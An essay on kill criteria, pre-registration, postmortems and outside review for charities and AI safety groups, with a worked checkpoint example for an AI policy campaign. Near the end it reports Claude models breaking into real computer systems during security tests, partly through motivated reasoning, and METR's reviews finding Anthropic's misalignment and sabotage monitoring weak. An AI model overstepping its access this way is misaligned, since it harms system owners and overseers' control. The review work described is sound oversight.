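Medical trials usually measure several outcomes, and some may improve by chance. If researchers test 20 outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they should expect about one to look like a success. Registering the main outcome in advance stops them from picking that one afterwards.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, all of which had been registered in advance, only two (8%) found such a benefit.

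Twelve of the later trials did find a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier share.

This was not a randomized test, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed, so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one alternative explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead. They do not claim that registration caused the decline. Very large trials often disappoint anyway, and *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

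Psychology has a stricter form of registration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The researchers think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both. But scientists choose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they are less sure about.

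A funder could copy this arrangement by promising to judge a group on whether it ran its test and reported the result, whatever the result was.

These studies are about what scientists report, but organizations also have to stop failing projects, and the evidence that advance criteria help them do so is mixed. Setting minimum targets reduced escalation of commitment in Simonson and Staw's 1992 experiment. But in the experiments in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, senior executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products, and having them set their own decision rules at launch did little to reduce it. People who write a rule for themselves can also waive it, so a criterion may work better if someone else enforces it.

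### A charity that closed its own programme

The nonprofit Evidence Action tests and expands anti-poverty programmes. One of them, No Lean Season, gave poor rural households in Bangladesh money to travel to a city for work during the season when food is short. In a 2014 trial, the offer of a loan raised the share of people who made the trip from 34% to 77%, according to an NPR story carried by WJCT (2019). Those who went earned enough to give their families an extra meal a day. The charity later raised $11 million to expand the programme to 160,000 households.

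The Global Innovation Fund supported at least 30,000 travel subsidies by the end of 2017, but made expansion towards 90,000 conditional on positive results from a large randomized trial.

The 2017 trial found no increase in migration, and so no increase in income or food. Evidence Action suspected that it had carried out the programme badly. According to Apolitical's *Scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints*, the charity's best guess was that it and its local partners had miscalculated the number of loans, and that staff then met their targets too quickly, without getting more people to migrate.

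Levitt and March observed that people often excuse a failed policy by blaming its execution, but Evidence Action also tested this explanation. It adjusted the programme, began another trial, and in November 2018 stopped raising money for it until the results were in. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had recommended No Lean Season, agreed that the programme no longer met GiveWell's standard for a top charity, but praised the programme's "unusually strong self-analysis and transparency". A charity that reports a bad result can therefore keep the respect of at least some funders.

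The programme ended in June 2019, before the second trial produced results. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* explains that the charity had heard allegations that its local partner tried to bribe a government agency. An outside investigation could not confirm any bribe, but Evidence Action had already dropped the partner. Finding a new partner and rebuilding the programme might have taken one to two years, and after the 2017 result Evidence Action did not think this was worth the effort. It still planned to finish the second trial so that others could use the findings.

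No Lean Season is therefore a good example of an organization acting on a test, but only partly an example of a kill criterion. The bad result stopped the fundraising, but Evidence Action might have gone on to fix the programme if it had kept its partner. It also judged its experimental programmes on general standards, such as cost-effectiveness and potential for scale, which leave more room for discretion than a numerical threshold and a deadline.

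### A worked example for an AI policy campaign

An AI policy group can write down what it expects to see, even though it can't run a randomized trial of a law. Suppose a group wants its state to require independent safety tests of the most powerful AI models. The campaign will cost $200,000 up to a checkpoint in June and another $400,000 after it. The group gives the campaign a 40% chance of working and values success at $1.2 million.

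At the checkpoint, the group will count how many legislators have sponsored the bill. It expects to have at least six sponsors 80% of the time if the strategy works and 30% of the time if it does not. Out of 100 campaigns like this one:

| | Would work | Would fail | Chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the checkpoint | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Misses the checkpoint | 8 | 42 | 16% |

By June the first $200,000 is a sunk cost. Spending the other $400,000 is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in three ($400,000 divided by $1.2 million). So the group should continue if it meets the checkpoint and stop if it misses, because continuing would on average gain $368,000 in the first case and lose $208,000 in the second.

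Leaders who waited until June to decide what a miss meant could easily misjudge it. The correct likelihood ratio for a miss is 0.29 (20% divided by 70%). If they talked themselves into 0.8, they would put the chance of success at 35%, just above the break-even point, and continue.

Out of every 100 campaigns, the rule ends eight that would have worked and continues 18 that will fail. A group that stops at a checkpoint may later hear, perhaps correctly, that it gave up too soon, but this doesn't show that the rule was bad.

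The group should also do this calculation before it starts. With the kill criterion, the campaign loses $16,000 on average, compared with $120,000 if the group always spends the full amount. The criterion is worth $104,000, but the campaign is still not quite worth launching. It would be worth launching if the first stage cost less than $184,000, or if the group expected to learn something useful for later campaigns.

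### What to write down

"Six sponsors by June" still leaves room for argument. Someone will ask whether a legislator counts if the bill no longer requires independent tests, or if they have promised to sponsor it in July. A more complete version might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Legislators who have formally sponsored a bill that requires independent testing |
| Date | June 30 |
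| Threshold | At least six, including one from each party |
| Who judges | A board member who did not plan the campaign |
| What happens next | If the group meets the threshold, it starts the second stage; otherwise it ends the campaign by July 31 and offers donors their share of the unspent money |
| Possible exceptions | If the legislature suspends its session, the group may extend the deadline once, by three months |

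The exceptions matter because almost any miss will have some explanation. A good exception covers an event that would make the group miss the target whether or not its strategy was sound, since the miss then has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An emergency that closes the legislature would qualify, but a budget fight probably wouldn't, because legislatures have one every year and the group should have allowed for it when choosing the threshold.

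The group also has to be able to afford to stop. If it hires ten organizers on contracts that run until December, ending the campaign in June will be expensive, and the staff will have strong reasons to find an exception. It could instead hire them until July and offer extensions if the campaign meets the checkpoint, although some good candidates will turn down such a short contract.

### How criteria go wrong

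Sometimes a threshold turns out to be unclear, as Anthropic's capability thresholds did. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* similarly criticizes OpenAI's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, because OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or said how long "several months" would be. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people also often state long-range forecasts too imprecisely for anyone to judge whether they were right. A group can catch this problem by inventing a few possible results, including awkward ones, and asking two people to judge separately whether each one meets the threshold. If they disagree, the group can fix the wording before real results come in.

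People may also choose a target because they expect to hit it. Suppose the group replaced its target of six sponsors with one of 20 meetings at legislators' offices, which it would meet 95% of the time if the strategy works and 90% if it does not. The annual report would look better, but meeting the target would raise the estimated chance that the strategy works only from 40% to 41%, and the criterion would be worth $8,000 instead of $104,000. A funder can check for this by asking how often a failing campaign would meet the target.

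Policy work is also hard to judge because its effects are slow and indirect. If a sound strategy would find six sponsors by June only 30% of the time, and an unsound one 20% of the time, missing that target would lower the chance of success to 37%. Because that is still above one in three, the group should continue whether or not it finds the sponsors, and the checkpoint can't help it decide. The group could choose a later date or a better measure. Otherwise, it should admit that it is committing the full $600,000 at the start.

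It may be hard to choose a deadline that is late enough. If SB 1047's sponsors had committed to give up unless California had a law by the end of 2024, they would have stopped nine months before Newsom signed SB 53. Whether that would have been a mistake is unclear, because people still dispute how much SB 1047 helped and how much SB 53 is worth. A group could instead choose a criterion that triggers a change of approach, such as drafting a narrower bill after a veto, rather than an end to all work.

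### Public, private and escrowed criteria

A published criterion is hard to change quietly, but opponents can also read it. If they know the group will quit unless it has six sponsors by June 30, they only have to persuade a few legislators to wait until July. Suppose this cuts a sound strategy's chance of meeting the checkpoint from 80% to 40%, while an unsound strategy's chance stays at 30%. After a miss, the campaign would still have a 36% chance of success, so continuing would be worthwhile, but a group that kept to its rule would stop. Allies may also hesitate to join a campaign that has announced when it might end.

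A private criterion avoids these problems, but only the staff and board can tell whether the group kept to it, and they may easily forget it. However, students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment were nearly as reluctant to abandon a judgment they had written on a sheet they would throw away as one they had signed, so a private written criterion may still make a group reluctant to drop it.

The group could also give the criterion to an outsider, such as a lawyer or funder, who keeps it secret until the deadline and then releases it.

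| | Public | Private | Escrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Anyone | Staff and board | The holder, then anyone after release |
| Can opponents use it | Yes | Only if it leaks | Only after release, unless it leaks |
| Changing it quietly | Difficult | Easy | Difficult if the holder is independent |

A group without a suitable outsider could publish a cryptographic hash of its criteria, a short code calculated from the document. Changing even a word of the document changes the code, so the group can keep the criteria private and later prove what it wrote. But unlike an outsider who holds the document, a hash can't prevent the group from publishing hashes of five different criteria and revealing only the one it met, or from keeping quiet about a criterion it missed.

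Escrow seems the best fit for campaigns with active opponents. The case for publication is stronger for an AI company's safety thresholds, because employees, customers and regulators rely on them. But publishing a badly chosen threshold makes it harder to correct, as Anthropic found.

### What AI safety groups have tried

No AI safety advocacy group appears to have published a campaign criterion as complete as the one for the six sponsors, but researchers have come closer. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, tools meant to separate the activity inside a language model into concepts people can understand. The team had invested heavily in them and reasoned that if the tools were ever going to help with hard safety problems, they should already make something new possible.

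The team chose the practical task of detecting users who want help with something harmful, and included jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that the detectors had not seen in training. It compared detectors built on sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are much simpler. The probes were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder detectors did clearly worse on the unfamiliar cases. The researchers wondered whether they had trained the autoencoders on the wrong sort of text, so they trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap. They then gave this line of research a lower priority.

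Smith and colleagues chose the measure and the comparison carefully, but they do not describe a result that would have made them stop. They said the experiment alone would not have changed their direction, and that other groups' negative results also influenced them. This seems reasonable, since the tools might have been badly suited to that one task, but it also left them free to decide how many negative results were enough.

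The same team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its work in 2024 had been "much slower than it could have been" because the team had tracked technical scores that were hard to relate to any real use. The team now recommends choosing a task only if success would persuade the researchers that they had made progress on their main goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the essay, warns that the more people optimize for such a task, the more likely it is to drift from that goal.

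A commenter on the team's essay objected to any planning of research around its expected impact, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team allows curiosity-driven research but recommends giving it a time limit and then testing the results on a practical task. A time limit is a weak kill criterion because it forces a decision without providing a basis for making it.

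The British research agency ARIA cancelled part of its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a plan to award £18 million to one organization to develop AI with verifiable safety guarantees, after paying up to five teams to prepare proposals. But AI models improved faster than the programme's director, David Dalrymple, had expected, and he came to think that many of the capabilities the money would pay for would soon exist anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that the competition would probably have no winner. One of them asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, but says he hadn't realized that stopping was an option. With a scheduled checkpoint, the team would have considered stopping even if no colleague had suggested it.

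### Funders that score their forecasts

Coefficient Giving asks its grantmakers to make predictions about their grants, such as a 70% chance that a group will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported the results across all the funder's causes. Staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had judged 743 of those true or false.

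The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. (Chang and colleagues used a scale twice as long.) The predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events staff called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence were the exception and came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these. The score was modest mainly because staff weren't very good at telling which events would happen and which would not. They spent seconds or minutes on most forecasts.

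The real record may be worse. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, often because the grant was still active, and those may differ from the rest. One example prediction was an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant, which is partly a prediction about the forecaster's own opinion.

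Coefficient Giving closed its separate fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such predictions.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. Events that GiveWell considered likely happened slightly less often than it forecast, and events it considered unlikely happened slightly more often. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees tended to be too optimistic about timing. In one case it gave a 60% chance that a water programme would meet a standard of cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but by then it lacked the data to redo the analysis. If this had been a kill criterion, GiveWell could not have applied it at the deadline.

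The annual State of AI Report, which covers the industry and does not come from a safety group, also grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Readers can check these grades, but whether a 48% success rate is good depends on how surprising the predictions were.

Scoring forecasts shows an organization how far to trust its own confidence, which it must know to set a sensible threshold. The group in the worked example guessed that it would find six sponsors 80% of the time with a good strategy and 30% of the time with a bad one. If past scores showed that its 80% predictions come true 60% of the time, a miss would leave a 28% chance of success instead of 16%. The group should still stop, but with much less room for error. The figures from Coefficient Giving and GiveWell don't show how often a missed forecast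 led either of them to end a grant.

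## Postmortems, outside reviewers and new decision-makers

When an organization misses a target, it has to work out why, and the people who know most about the project are usually the ones who chose it. The organization can ask them to write a postmortem, give the next decision to someone else, or invite an outsider to check their reasoning.

### How a postmortem works

A postmortem is a written review, done after a project or failure, of what happened and what should change. Suppose an advocacy group wanted six sponsors for its bill by the end of June and found three. Its staff would first put together a timeline from emails and calendars, noting beside each event what they believed at the time. For March, they might write that two legislators had promised to sponsor the bill and that the team gave the campaign a 50% chance. They would then look for causes and agree on changes. Each change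 needs a named person and a date, because otherwise everyone can agree that the group should talk to opponents earlier and nobody will do it.

The staff should use documents to establish what they believed earlier, since memory is unreliable. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A director who was 50% confident in March may likewise remember having had serious doubts, which would make it seem that there was no misjudgment to explain.

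Aviation investigators and many software companies use blameless postmortems, which assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew and ask what made the mistake easy to make. If a programmer deletes a customer database, the useful question is why one command could delete it. The practical reason to avoid blame is that people who expect punishment hide what they know. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and the law bars people suing for damages from using accident investigators' conclusions as evidence. Charities have no such protection, which is part of why Effective Ventures said so little about FTX.

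Blameless postmortems suit a group of ten less well than an airline, because if one person chose the group's strategy, everyone knows who it was. Sometimes the cause is one person's repeated poor judgment, and the board then has to deal with that separately.

AI companies write postmortems too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because someone had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, including motivated reasoning. It also described the changes the company had made since.

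This account was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. It found that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering transcripts to share with the nonprofit METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing transcripts for METR's review therefore exposed the mistake before METR had read them.

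### What debriefs improve

The best evidence for reviewing past work comes from research on debriefs, which are short discussions after a task. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, so a typical person or team that held one did better than about 75% of those that did not. The effect was similar for individuals and teams, and in simulations and real work.

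Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only discussions in which people took an active part, aimed to learn rather than to appraise anyone, talked about specific events, and drew on more than one source of information. A meeting where the director explains what went wrong would not qualify.

Most debrief research concerns tasks that people repeat and that produce quick, clear results. A surgical team can discuss an operation in the afternoon and try a change the next morning. An advocacy group may run one campaign for a law every two years, with different legislators each time. By the next campaign it will have forgotten some details, and it won't soon find out whether its new approach is better. The average effect of debriefs on policy work is probably a good deal smaller than 0.67, though nobody seems to have measured it.

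Debriefs also mostly help people do the same task better. A group that debriefs after every meeting with a legislator may become very good at those meetings without asking whether it should be campaigning for that bill. The group needs a postmortem of the whole strategy to answer that question, and the debrief studies are only indirect evidence that such postmortems work.

### The Center for AI Policy's closure

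The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, closed in 2025 after about two years. It had drafted a licensing system for advanced AI and held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. Shortly before it closed, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations, writing that the group was doing extremely important work and doing it well, but would have to shut down unless it found money within 30 days.

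A former staff member was less sure of this in a later published account. The writer said that nobody really knew how much the group had achieved, although three congressional offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills. The group had hired too quickly, which left people in the wrong jobs and the team short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about direction, and two of the founding team left early. The writer also blamed funders for demanding too much of advocacy groups and favouring research.

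While working on the account, the writer talked to people who knew the funders and came to think that the group's own mistakes had mattered more than the writer had believed. This was a real change of mind, and it went against the writer's own side. But the writer also wanted readers to donate to AI safety advocacy, and that request is easier to make if funders have been too strict. Checking whether the funders that turned the group down were supporting other advocacy groups at the time would help show whether the group's mistakes or the funders' bias mattered more. The writer says that most funders had put at least a little money into advocacy, which counts slightly against the idea that they were simply biased.

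The writer reports that nobody consulted thought the group had done harm on balance. This is weak evidence, because few people would tell a former employee that it had. The account also has no timeline of what leaders believed when, and nobody was left at the Center to apply its lessons, but the writer did collect the group's internal documents for anyone who wants to start a successor.

### Giving the decision to someone else

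In several experiments on self-justification, people invested less in a failing project when someone else had chosen it. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross therefore recommended that organizations let someone other than the person who chose a project decide whether to continue it.

A 1997 study of real banks provides some support. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that they set aside more money for problem loans, and wrote more of them off, after senior managers had left. The new managers may have been more honest about the loans because they hadn't made them. But they also had a selfish reason to write loans off early, since their predecessors would take the blame for the losses and later results would look better. The study shows that new managers behaved differently, but not that they judged the loans more accurately.

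*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested the advice on 123 employees of an international engineering firm who had managerial experience. The employees imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget pursuing a sale, which now looked likely to go to a competitor. They could stop, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of earning back the whole $100,000. Stopping was the better choice, because it would lose $60,000, while continuing would lose $80,000 on average.

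Half of them read that they had approved the spending, and the rest that a predecessor had. Some read that the decision had shown good judgment even though it was turning out badly, and others that it had shown poor judgment and could be seen as a disaster. These are the numbers who chose to continue:

| | Told it was poor judgment | Told it was good judgment |
|---|---|---|
| They had approved the spending | 9 of 29 (31%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
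| A predecessor had approved it | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

Changing the decision-maker made little difference overall, since 50% of original managers continued, compared with 45% of new ones. Changing managers helped a lot if the original manager had been reassured, but seemed to hurt if the original manager had been blamed.

The employees also said how likely winning the sale had to be for them to continue. The break-even chance is 40%, because a 60% chance of losing $100,000 is an average loss of $60,000, the same as the certain loss from stopping. People who had inherited the project required 40% or 41% on average, almost exactly the break-even chance. Those responsible for it required 29% if they had been reassured, which is too low, and 49% if they had been blamed, which is too high. This favours new decision-makers, although 26 of the 58 people who inherited the project had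 just chosen to continue at a 20% chance.

Staw and Ross had also recommended reassurance, expecting it to make failure less frightening and so easier to admit. It had the opposite effect in this experiment, but making failure less threatening worked well in Simonson and Staw's later study. Perhaps people who hear that they showed good judgment conclude that the project is still a good one. If so, a blameless postmortem that calls the mistake understandable should also say plainly that the project is failing. But Barton and colleagues changed the wording of the choice along with the feedback (some people could "save" $40,000 and others had to "accept a loss" of $60,000), so the reassurance may not have been the cause. In addition, the employees only imagined having made the first decision.

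### When people avoid triggering the remedy

In a 2002 paper, Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied a bank's loans to businesses. The bank's own lenders rated how risky each borrower was. If a lender downgraded a borrower far enough, the bank would monitor the loan more closely or give it to a different lender. Both measures reduced escalation of commitment. But some lenders avoided downgrading borrowers who were getting into trouble, apparently because they did not want the bank to step in.

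A remedy can therefore work well where it is used and still do little good overall. Suppose 100 projects are failing, and their managers admit it in 80 cases. When the managers decide what to do themselves, they stop 40% of those 80, or 32 projects. The organization then starts giving every admitted failure to a new manager, and the new managers stop 75% of the projects they receive. If the original managers respond by admitting failure in only 40 cases, the new managers will stop 30 projects, two fewer than before. Someone who looked only at the projects that changed hands would see a stopping rate of 75%, up from 40%, and think the rule had worked.

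The lenders could avoid the intervention because they controlled the rating. Karnofsky described a similar pressure at Anthropic, whose own staff judged whether models had reached the thresholds that could require a pause. An organization can reduce the problem by having someone else do the rating, or by replacing the decision-maker on a fixed date, however well the project seems to be going. But replacing people on a fixed date will sometimes remove someone who was running the project well.

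### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can check a judgment without taking over the decision. Since 2025, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. Anthropic shared unredacted reports and other internal material for two of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the second of which covered a later model.

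In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field had persuaded it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

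In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that models act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its assessment of that part of the report on October 20 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

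METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable one may not be safe, and Anthropic was already training the model's successors.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a published review a little less informative, because the public might never see a less favorable one.

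Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review, but had not done so by August, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's safety policy.

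METR's criticism is some evidence of independence, because a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call Anthropic's report "far from adequate". Friendship could still affect METR's judgment in less visible ways, such as how much benefit of the doubt it gives when the evidence is unclear. In each review, METR has criticized the argument but accepted the conclusion. That may be because the conclusions were right, but its independence will be harder to maintain when it thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic disagrees.

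The terms have since improved in some ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR could see far more with this access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Outsiders therefore have a better-informed reviewer but must take more of its reasoning on trust, which makes its independence more important.

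On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR may have influenced that decision, or both may have reached similar views from the same evidence. Outsiders also can't tell whether METR's criticism contributed to Anthropic's decision later that month to delay its next training run. METR has no power to require such changes.

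### What a group of ten can afford

An AI safety nonprofit with ten staff can't give anyone access to 481 million transcripts, and it doesn't need to. The table lists the remedies from strongest to weakest evidence, with rough guesses of their costs.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost to a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Short debrief after each repeated task | Many controlled studies, though few on work like this | An hour for each person involved |
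| Someone new decides whether to continue | Supportive data from banks, mixed experiments | Two or three days of a board member's time |
| Postmortem of a whole project | Indirect, from debriefs and individual cases | One to two weeks of one person's time |
| Outside review | Individual cases in which reviewers found errors | $5,000 to $15,000 for a short review |

The first two also take the fewest resources, so a small group could reasonably start with them. The evidence for the last two is about equally thin, but a postmortem takes fewer resources than an outside review and makes the review easier, because the reviewer can start from the postmortem's timeline.

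Replacing the director would also put someone new in charge, but a small group could lose months of work and many of its relationships with legislators. It is better to keep the director and let someone else decide whether to continue. In a group of ten, most of the staff probably helped to choose the strategy or joined because they liked it, so the decision-maker should be a board member who arrived later, or the director of a similar group who wants the same favour in return. The group should also set the decision date when the project starts. Otherwise the director will have to ask for the decision, and will be in the same position as a lender deciding whether to downgrade a borrower.
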